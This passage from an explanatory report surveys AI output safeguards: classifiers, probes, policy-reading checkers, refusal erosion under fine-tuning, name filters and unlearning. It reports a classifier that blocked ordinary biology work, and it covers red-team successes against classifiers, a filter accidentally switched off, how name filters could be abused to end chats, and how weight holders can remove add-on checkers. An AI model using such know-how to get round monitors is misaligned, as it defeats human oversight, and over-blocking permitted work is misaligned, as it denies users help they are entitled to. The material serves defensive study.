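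Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and the growing answer together. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the new one (0.0089 per thousand). The new design cost about 50% more to run because a larger model had to read the answers.

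These counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong and each attempt were independent, the new one would do better by at least this much by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger with two later systems included that also judge question and answer together. The three systems together had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, and such a gap would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. Part of the improvement may have other causes, since the later systems also used newer models and the tests differed in their questions and rewards.

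### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

Checking every conversation with a second language model takes a lot of computation, and most conversations have nothing to do with weapons. The final 2026 system therefore starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity. The chatbot already computes this activity to write its answer, so the probe only has to multiply each value by a learned weight and add up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

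Each of the probe's training examples has one label for the whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those sentences as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's score there. If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 2, the later passage counts about 400 (e⁶) times as much, so rating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the error. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger an alarm.

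When the probe's score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone, partly because they make different mistakes, so one can catch what the other misses. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other.

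Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe would pass about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier, and the system would refuse about 0.05% of all exchanges. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1%.

Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the first version's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the old design, and the new rate is only about a third lower than that. The saving in computing is much clearer, since the new system needs 3.5% of the old design's extra computing.

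The checker's probe reads the internal activity of a particular chatbot, so a new chatbot needs a new probe, whereas a shield on a water tank stays valid when the controller changes.

### When the list changes

Changing the list requires retraining the classifier but not the chatbot. Someone has to rewrite the list, generate new examples, train on them, set the thresholds again and test for misses and false blocks. Checkers that take the policy as text avoid the training step.

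Anthropic went through this process in the summer of 2026. It had launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology, because its tests suggested that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained that harmless requests set off the classifier and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

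Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the correction, which took several weeks. The company rewrote the list to describe permitted harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually get through, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still does not. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful content but gives no miss rate, so the announcement does not show whether the change let more harmful requests through.

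A separate layer also lets one model serve users under different rules. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while vetted security specialists and life scientists can apply for Mythos, which permits more of their work. With refusal training alone, Anthropic would have to train and maintain two sets of weights, or teach one model to recognise who is entitled to an answer.

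### What the classifiers do not stop

Determined testers got past the first version of these systems in a public test in 2025, and experts later defeated an intermediate version of the 2026 system. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that several leading models do not meet its minimal standard for such safeguards.

Filters also have theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that models can exist whose harmful prompts no filter can tell from harmless ones if the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see inside it. The models in the proof are artificial, so the result rules out a guarantee that such filters work for every model, but it does not show that they fail on any particular chatbot. The result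 also does not cover Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal activity.

A classifier can also fail because it is switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and record-keeping on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models, from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. The setting violated Schneider's condition that nothing may bypass the monitor, even though nobody had attacked the system. A setting like this cannot turn off trained refusals, because they are part of the model's weights.

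Anthropic has since added a check that runs after the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the chatbot receives a short instruction to assess the conversation it just had. It reports whether the request was potentially harmful and how urgently a person should look at it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones.

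A 1% rate would be far too high for blocking because it would stop up to 10,000 harmless conversations in a million, compared with about 500 refusals of any kind under the 2026 classifiers. It is more acceptable for choosing which conversations to review. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

### Training the chatbot to suit its checker

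Developers can also retrain the chatbot so that its checker makes fewer mistakes, for example by rewarding the chatbot for answers that the checker lets through. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this backfires, because the chatbot learns to write answers that barely pass. The checker makes the most mistakes on answers near the threshold, both blocking harmless ones and passing harmful ones.

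A simple case shows why the threshold is the worst place to be. Let t be the probability that an answer is harmful, and suppose that each correct decision is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. Letting the answer through is then worth 1 − 2t on average, and blocking it is worth 2t − 1. A checker with a threshold of 0.5 always takes the better option, which is worth

|1 − 2t| = 2 × |t − 0.5|.

This is zero at the threshold and rises to 1 at either end. Ball and Haupt prove a more general version, which assumes that as the score rises, blocking never becomes less valuable and letting the answer through never becomes more valuable. If the two are worth the same at the threshold, the system's value is lowest there.

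Their method, Boundary Guidance, fine-tunes the chatbot with the reward

R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where t is now the checker's score and u is another model's rating of how helpful the answer is. An answer with a score of 0.45 earns only 0.05 from the second term, while one with a score of 0.05 earns 0.45. So does an answer with a score of 0.95, because the checker will almost certainly block it.

Ball and Haupt tested four small models with the checker on, before and after this training. GPT-4.1 rated the results.

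| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell in every case. The changes in helpfulness for the 7B and 14B Qwen models could be due to chance. The helpfulness term matters most for the smallest model. Without it, that model's helpfulness on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24.

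The reward is as high for a plainly harmful answer as for a plainly harmless one, so a chatbot trained this way depends on its checker, as the drone trained with its safety layer did. Running it without the checker could be more dangerous than running the original chatbot. If a new rule moves the checker's threshold, the chatbot's answers could also end up close to the new threshold, and the developer might have to repeat the fine-tuning.

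### How later fine-tuning erodes refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot for a specific task, such as sorting news articles or solving mathematics problems. This can undo the chatbot's refusal training even when the new examples are harmless. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, explain that refusal training uses relatively little data and often makes only modest changes to the weights. Later training can overwrite those changes while improving the new skill.

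Aliev and colleagues measured the loss by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 12 ordinary tasks. Depending on the model and the list of prompts, the models gave harmful replies to 0.2–4.7% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and to 19–31% afterward, averaged over the tasks. The rate varied widely by task. On one list, Llama's rate was 85.6% after training on general instructions but only 0.8% after training on news articles.

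Some researchers try to limit the damage by adding safety material to the documents from which a model first learns. This makes the model's refusals more durable, but it is expensive and can leave the model less capable. Shang and colleagues instead used a small model trained in this way as a teacher. A standard model wrote replies to safety prompts, and the teacher's predictions corrected it token by token. Fine-tuning the corrected model on mathematics later raised the success rate of attacks by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model with ordinary refusal training.

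Another way is to limit the damage during fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab cap the share of safety examples that may get noticeably worse, and check each training step against that cap. If a step would exceed the cap, they make the smallest correction that keeps it within the limit. This is the same idea as projection, applied to a change in the weights instead of a robot's command.

The tests were severe, with harmful examples making up half of the data. In one test, the models were trained to judge whether texts were positive or negative. Qwen 3.5 4B gave harmful replies to 35% of the test prompts before this training, 34% after training with the cap, and 55% after training without it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79%, 78% and 91%. The method therefore kept both models about as safe as they were at the start, though neither was very safe then. It also roughly doubled the time per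 training step and reduced what Qwen learned from mathematics training. Qwen's accuracy reached only 27% with the cap, compared with 63% without it.

### Restoring refusals with an added component

Both of these methods require control over the training. HyperSafe, built by Aliev and colleagues, works on an already fine-tuned model. It adds a side network, about 3% to 4% of the model's size, which uses the model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts. If it detects one, the user receives a refusal. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual, with its weights unchanged.

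Training a side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so HyperSafe uses another network, the generator, to produce each one. HyperSafe runs 50 sample prompts from the new task through the fine-tuned model and averages the model's internal activity at each layer. The generator then calculates all the side network's weights from these averages in a single pass. Aliev and colleagues had already trained the generator on 18 other tasks for the same base model.

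The table compares HyperSafe with OneShot, a retraining method that fine-tunes the model again on a single safety example. It shows averages over the 12 tasks, with the range across the three lists of harmful prompts.

| Version | Llama 3 8B, harmful replies | Llama 3 8B, task accuracy | Qwen2 7B, harmful replies | Qwen2 7B, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2–4.0% | 47.7% | 0.6–4.7% | 53.4% |
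| Fine-tuned for the task | 22.2–23.3% | 69.3% | 18.6–30.8% | 73.0% |
| OneShot | 0.4–2.3% | 54.0% | 0.8–6.6% | 66.6% |
| HyperSafe | 0.0–0.1% | 68.5% | 0.0–0.1% | 72.8% |

OneShot restored most of the refusals but removed much of what Llama had learned from the fine-tuning. HyperSafe restored more of them and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, although Llama's accuracy on news articles fell by 3.5 points. On the two lists of prompts that HyperSafe had not seen in training, it missed almost none, while Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose checker with 12 billion weights, missed 6.5% and 6.7%.

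These tests used fixed lists of harmful prompts and models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They are much easier than Anthropic's tests, in which people were paid to defeat the classifiers. HyperSafe judges only the prompt, so it shares the weakness of Anthropic's original question classifier. It protects a model only when the side network is attached, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

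## Moderation rules that keep changing: checkers that read the written policy

Anthropic took several weeks to correct its biology classifier in 2026 because a new list of rules required retraining it. Many moderation rules change faster than that. For example, a platform may want to ban a new scam within a day. It may also want to apply different rules to children and adults.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains why ordinary classifiers are slow to follow such changes. People label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns from those examples, not from the policy itself. It infers the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Suppose a gaming forum has banned all posts about cheating software and now wants to allow posts that warn other players about it. The old labels mark both kinds of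 post as violations, so the classifier hasn't learned to tell them apart. The forum has to relabel the examples and train the classifier again.

The alternative is a checker that reads both the policy and the content and decides whether the policy forbids the content. The forum would then only have to add a sentence to its policy. Unlike the gates that NOMOS compiles from policy text, this checker needs no fixed list of conditions, so it can apply rules that depend on what a post means, for example on whether it is a warning or an advertisement.

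### OpenAI's policy-reading checkers

OpenAI released two checkers of this kind in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with about 120 and 20 billion weights. Anyone can download them. Each writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so a developer can see how it applied the policy and reword an unclear passage.

Both are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's open language models and follow the approach of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. To train that tool, OpenAI gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its judgements matched those of human experts. This taught the model to apply written policies, including ones it has never seen. OpenAI can therefore change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

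The reasoning takes a lot of computing, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches. To reduce this, small classifiers first pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. Part of the original problem therefore remains, since a new rule has no effect on content the small classifiers miss. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs while the user is receiving the answer. OpenAI can still step in if it finds a violation, but the user may already have read part of the text.

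### What the scores mean for a hard rule

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the checkers applied several policies to each text at once. An answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the 120b model 46.3%, the 20b model 43.6% and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode 43.2%. Before the extra training, the 120b model had scored 32.5%.

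These figures count a case as correct only if the checker judges every policy correctly, so its accuracy on each policy is higher. If a test combined ten policies and a checker judged each one correctly 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right in about 46% of cases (0.926¹⁰). With three policies, the same score would correspond to only 77% per policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. The score also treats all mistakes alike, so a checker that correctly blocks a forbidden text but names the wrong policy still fails the test.

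On two public tests, the 120b model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really break the policy, with recall, the share of violations that the checker flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If precision and recall were both 82.9%, the checker would miss about one violation in six. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and recommends one for complex risks where accuracy matters most.

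The checker's verdict is an estimate, even if a company writes "never" in its policy. With a checker that reads the policy, unlike an ordinary classifier, an operator can enforce a new rule within minutes, before anyone has measured how often the checker misses violations of it. People still have to label test examples under the new rule to measure this, though far fewer than they would need for training. The checker's written reasoning can't replace such a test. OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented content or reflect a different policy from the one supplied.

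### Whether the verdict follows the policy

A checker that accepts a written policy as input may make little use of it. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training on fixed labels, which teaches a checker to associate certain content with "unsafe". When an operator puts a new policy in the prompt, the checker may still classify content by the old association.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested a checker on rules that were not in its training set. They started with about 500 handwritten rules for business chatbots, such as a ban on offering discounts. They expanded these to 5,000 with the help of language models and combined them into 40,000 policies with matching conversations. They trained the checker on this material and on ordinary safety data, then tested it on 543 conversations.

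The largest DynaGuard model, with 8 billion weights, had an F1 score of 73.1% on the test. GPT-4o mini scored 70.1%, and Llama Guard 3, a checker built around fixed categories of harm, scored 13.1%. DynaGuard's score fell by less than a percentage point when it gave its verdict without reasoning first. When another model, Ministral 8B, revised its answers using DynaGuard's explanations of what was wrong, the share of instructions it followed correctly rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other checkers did not help. Some rules in this research, such as a limit of three sentences per answer, do not need a learned checker, because a program can count sentences.

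A checker can do well on unseen rules without reading them, because a conversation in which a customer presses a chatbot for a forbidden discount may look suspicious whatever the policy says. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by taking conversations that broke a rule and removing only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model half its size, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard's accuracy on another test also fell by 7.4 percentage points when the same rules appeared in a different order. Special training had made DynaGuard better at finding violations, but DynaGuard seems to have relied more on how the conversation looked than a model without that training would.

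#### Adding and lifting bans

Bai and colleagues at Ant Group trained SingGuard, which checks both text and images, to avoid this shortcut. They showed it the same content under different policies, with rules added, removed, narrowed or widened, and worked out the correct label under each one. They then tested it on four kinds of change, with 500 examples of each. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for SingGuard with full reasoning and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without this training.

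| Status under the usual policy | Status under the new policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbidden by a different rule | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Allowed | Allowed | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Forbidden | Allowed | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Allowed | Forbidden | 38.0% | 57.0% |

All of SingGuard's gain came from content that a new rule forbids, but it still missed 43% of that content. An operator who adds an urgent ban therefore could not rely on SingGuard alone to enforce it. SingGuard was no better than the general model at recognising that an old ban no longer applied, and wrongly blocked 28% of newly allowed content.

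#### One image under opposite policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built on pairs of policies that treat the same image differently. For example, a medical education site may allow a picture of an exposed body that a children's site must block. The test combines 265 images with 28 policies. A checker scores a point for a pair only if it allows the image under one policy and blocks it under the other. A checker that always blocks would be right in about half the individual cases but score zero on the pairs.

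| Checker | Correct verdicts | Policy Shift Score | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2% | 3.2 | 2.08 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8 | 0.27 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0% | Not measured | Not measured |

GuardReasoner is a specialised checker, yet it almost never changed its verdict correctly. PolicyShiftGuard was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the training raised the model's pair score from 4.8 to 72.1.

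The most important part of that training also used pairs. Let s⁺ be the model's score for "block" under the policy that forbids the image, and s⁻ its score under the policy that allows it. Training adds the penalty

max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻)),

where m is the required gap. If m is 1 and the scores are 0.9 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.8. The model can't reduce it by becoming stricter or more lenient in general, because that moves both scores together. It has to respond to the difference between the policies. Without this penalty, the average F1 score fell from 76.9% to 59.2%.

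The result is weaker on policies that differ from those in the main training set. On 12 such policies, PolicyShiftGuard was correct in 69.9% of cases and Gemini in 78.3%, although PolicyShiftGuard still did better on the pairs. An operator with unusual rules might be better off with the general model if it can accept a delay of several seconds.

Song and colleagues produced the correct labels with a method that could also be used to build a checker. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. A program then applied each policy to the answers that most of the models gave. A checker built this way could still misread an image, but it would apply the policy exactly, and a policy change would require editing only the program. The checker would fail when a new policy depended on a fact that the questions did not cover.

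### How much reasoning a checker needs

Reasoning before the verdict usually helps a model that has had no special training. In Song and colleagues' test, reasoning raised the pair score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 4.4 to 17.8. But the time per verdict rose from 0.09 to 20 seconds, which is far too long for a chat. In PolicyShiftGuard, however, the version trained to reason had an average F1 score of 64.6%, 12.3 points below the version that answers at once.

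SingGuard can limit detailed reasoning to cases where its first verdict is uncertain. It first answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and compares the probabilities it assigned to the two words. If one is clearly more likely, it stops there. Otherwise, it goes through the policy rule by rule. On the test with changed policies, immediate verdicts were right 72.0% of the time and took 0.43 seconds, while full reasoning was right 74.2% of the time and took 7.28 seconds. The mixed method was right 73.8% of the time and took 0.67 seconds, which kept most of the accuracy gain in less than a tenth of the time full reasoning took.

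Letting the first verdict decide whether to continue is risky, because a checker that follows an old habit may be confident and wrong. Bai and colleagues also found that the reasoning tended to justify the first verdict instead of testing it, so in the last stage of training they rewarded the model for its final answer and left the first word out of the update.

LPG, the checker that Li and colleagues developed, shortens the reasoning itself. A reasoning model normally writes its thoughts as text, one token at a time. LPG instead takes ten steps in which it feeds its internal activity back in as the next input without turning it into words. Four steps deal with the user's intention and six with the policy. LPG learned these steps from a larger model that reasons in text. After the steps, it writes only the verdict and the number of any rule that the content breaks. A reviewer can look up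 that rule but can't read the steps.

| Checker | GuardSet-X | DynaBench, altered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in text | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.38 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.30 s |
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.75 s |

The table shows accuracy on two sets of policies. LPG averages 84.5%, well above DynaGuard's 76.7%, and is about 11 times as fast as the model that reasons in text. But almost all of its lead over DynaGuard comes from GuardSet-X, and LPG had trained on other examples from that set, while DynaGuard had not. Both had trained on DynaBench, which Hoover and colleagues created. Li and colleagues altered the DynaBench test by shuffling the rules and sometimes removing the one that the content broke. On the altered test, the two checkers were almost equally accurate, and both were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The evidence for LPG's speed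 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it follows changed policies better than DynaGuard.

### Learning rules from users' corrections

All of these checkers need someone to write the new rule, but some norms are hard to write down in advance, such as what employees of a particular company may tell one another. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that learns such norms from users' corrections while the checker's weights stay fixed.

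When users report a wrong decision, a language model turns the report into a general rule. For example, one rule allows professionals in confidential roles to share public information. The system stores the rules and adds relevant ones to the checker's prompt in later cases. If similar cases have had opposite outcomes, the system also writes narrower rules. Under one of these, colleagues may share information to coordinate routine work, but may not share a client's insurance details without a clear need.

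A single mistaken report could create a bad rule, so LiSA uses a general rule only once it has enough evidence. It treats the rule's accuracy as unknown and calculates a cautious lower estimate from the number of cases that confirm or contradict it, including the reports that gave rise to it. If s cases confirm the rule and none contradict it, the estimate is

δ^(1/(s + 1)),

where δ is the accepted chance that the true accuracy is lower. With δ at 5%, one confirmation gives an estimate of 22%, and 20 confirmations give 87%. A simple success rate would be 100% in both cases.

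Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on decisions about privacy and harmful requests to agents. With a small Gemini model as the checker, the average F1 score rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When they reversed the labels of 20% of the reports, the score was 0.917 with the evidence requirement and 0.854 without it.

These were simulated deployments, in which the system received corrections for the cases it got wrong. Real users have little reason to report a miss that gave them what they wanted. The false reports were also random, whereas users who wanted to weaken the checker could all send the same one. LiSA regularly rebuilds its rules from all the reports it has collected, so when the official policy changes, an operator would have to remove the reports made under the old policy, or the system could keep learning from them.

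### Training the policy into the main model

OpenAI also trains the reasoning models that write the answers on the text of its safety policies, in addition to examples of good behaviour. The models then reason about the policies before they answer. OpenAI calls this deliberative alignment and reports that it works significantly better than earlier safety training. An advantage over checkers that can only pass or block is that the model can fit the whole answer to the policy, for example by helping with the harmless part of a request.

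When the policy changes, Safety Reasoner needs only the new text, but the main model has learned the old policy in its weights. The provider has to prepare new training material, train the model, check that it has not become worse at other things and release the new version. Every older model still on offer needs the same work, or it keeps following the old rules. In the meantime, the provider can put the new rules in the prompt, but the service agents fine-tuned on an airline-style policy followed such corrections poorly.

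OpenAI faced this situation when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, it announced that it had reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also changed some default behaviour, added guidance on how models should use context and dropped much of the detailed advice on style.

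OpenAI has published the new Spec, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), reports that current models do not yet fully meet it and that OpenAI is looking for new training methods to teach it. The gap may be small in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and effect. He also criticised many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to show a model what to do in difficult cases.

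A policy-reading checker could immediately enforce the Spec's firm safety boundaries by blocking answers that cross them. But under the Spec, models should also help people understand their choices and decide for themselves. A checker can reject an answer that fails to do this, but the main model still has to be able to write a better one.

### GOV.UK Chat: a rented model

Many organisations use another company's model. In *Output guardrails* (2024), the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, explained why it chose a checking layer. Testers had got the chatbot to give problematic answers, and the team did not believe better prompts would solve this.

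The record, dated 9 July 2024, compares three options. The first was to run several checks, each with its own call to a language model, which would be flexible and easy to understand but slow and expensive. The second was a single call covering all the rules, which would be faster and cheaper, but the long prompt might cause mistakes. The third was to fine-tune a model on artificial questions and answers. The team expected this to give accurate and well-adapted results, but it would need a large training set and further training later, and each answer would cost more. The record does not make clear whether the fine-tuned model would have written the answers or checked them.

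The team chose the single call, in which GPT-4o checks the chatbot's finished answer against all the rules. If the answer breaks a rule, the user sees a standard message. This check had shown good accuracy in tests and used fewer resources than the alternatives. The deadline for a live pilot also influenced the decision.

The team had done some preliminary work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but decided not to continue. According to the record, this meant there would be no evidence-based comparison of the two approaches. The decision therefore shows what a small team with a deadline found practical, but not which method would have produced fewer bad answers.

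According to the record, the team also planned to watch false blocks in particular during the pilot, because they would make the chatbot less useful. Because only a closed group would use the service, the team accepted that the check would miss some inappropriate answers. That reason would no longer apply once the chatbot was open to the public.

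## Names and song lyrics that must no longer appear: filtering or unlearning

Moderation rules usually describe a kind of content, such as advertisements for cheating software, but some concern one particular person or text. For example, someone may ask a company to erase their personal data, or a court may forbid it to reproduce a song's lyrics, after the model has learned the material. The company can then block the name or text in the output, or train a new model without the material. It can also change the existing model's weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the material, which researchers call unlearning.

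### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name David Mayer came up. 404 Media reported that the chatbot showed an error message and ended the chat, and that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. Users soon found three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

At least one of the six, the Australian mayor Hood, had threatened to sue. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was a whistleblower. According to TechSpot, OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the untrue statements. The programmer Willison (2024) noted that many of the other names also belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT had defamed them. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argues that OpenAI hard-coded the names to avoid legal threats.

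The filter seems to have checked ChatGPT's answers. One user wrote David Mayer's name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. The prompt did not contain the name, but the chat still ended.

A filter like this takes effect immediately and needs no training, because a program only has to search for a string of letters. It can be removed just as quickly. ZME Science reported that David Mayer's name worked again within a day, while the other five names stayed blocked.

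The difficulty is in specifying the rule. OpenAI presumably wanted to prevent false statements about one Brian Hood, but the filter blocked the name itself, so it also stopped conversations about the many other people called Brian Hood. A teacher with that name who asked ChatGPT to improve his CV would have had the chat cut off. The filter also missed text it was presumably meant to catch. IFLScience found that "David Meyer" and other spellings passed, and a false answer about "the Australian mayor in the bribery case" would have passed too, since it does not contain the name.

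Each false block was also more disruptive because it ended the chat instead of deleting a sentence. Anyone who wanted to stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page could have tried putting one of the names in the page's text.

Willison adds that the block affected only OpenAI's own ChatGPT apps. The API, through which other companies use the same models in their products, still produced the names. The block therefore could not protect Hood from false statements in those products, so it did not meet Schneider's condition that no output may bypass the monitor.

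### Complaints about false personal data

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb argues that hiding false personal data does not correct it. Its complaints cite the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The first complaint, in 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

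In the second, more serious case, ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, accuses OpenAI of violating the accuracy rule. On its case page, noyb says it wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and the complaint was still pending in November 2026.

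ChatGPT no longer tells the story about Holmen. According to heise online, noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's internet access, which lets it look a person up before answering. Searching changes the information the model receives but not its weights, so it might still invent something about Holmen when it answers without searching.

The other two remedies also have problems in Holmen's case. The model made up the story, so the training data probably contains no source for it that a company could delete. Training without the documents that do mention Holmen could make matters worse, because a model that has less information about a person may make up more. Fine-tuning the model to say that it has no information about him would address the complaint better. But this would be another rule learned from examples, with no guarantee that the model would follow it for every wording of the question.

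### Removing information and suppressing output

The strictest definition of unlearning uses retraining as its standard, as Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. Let A(D) be the model that results from training on the dataset D, let F be the material to forget, and let U be the unlearning method. Training involves random choices, so A(D) can turn out differently each time. The definition requires that

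U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F).

Someone who examined the weights could then not tell whether the developer had unlearned the material or never used it.

Retraining meets this standard automatically if the developer finds all of F. This can be hard because information about a person may be spread over many documents, and a well-known lyric may appear on fan pages, in reviews and in forum posts. Each retraining also costs as much as the original training, so a company can hardly repeat it for every request.

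Unlearning methods try to get a similar result with much less computation. A common one, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step. If w stands for the weights, L for the model's error on a text and η for the size of the step, ordinary training and gradient ascent change the weights as follows:

training: w ← w − η∇L
gradient ascent: w ← w + η∇L

An ordinary training step on a text makes the model more likely to produce it, and a reversed step makes it less likely. The same weights also help the model write about other things, so too many reversed steps can make it worse overall. GradDiff, one of the methods that *GUARD* (2025) uses for comparison, therefore combines reversed steps with ordinary training on material the model should keep. Other methods train the model to refuse rather than give its old answer.

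In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different aims, removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, and suppression, which keeps certain information out of the outputs. They warn that treating these aims as interchangeable leads to confusion about which laws a method can help a company obey.

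Keeping a name or lyric out of a model's outputs and removing it from the weights are separate aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. A filter suppresses a lyric but leaves the weights as they were. A model trained without the lyric can still output it if a user pastes it into the prompt or the chatbot finds it on the web. The model may also have learned enough about a person from other documents to infer a fact that someone wanted removed. Training a model to refuse questions about a song changes the weights but may leave the words in them.

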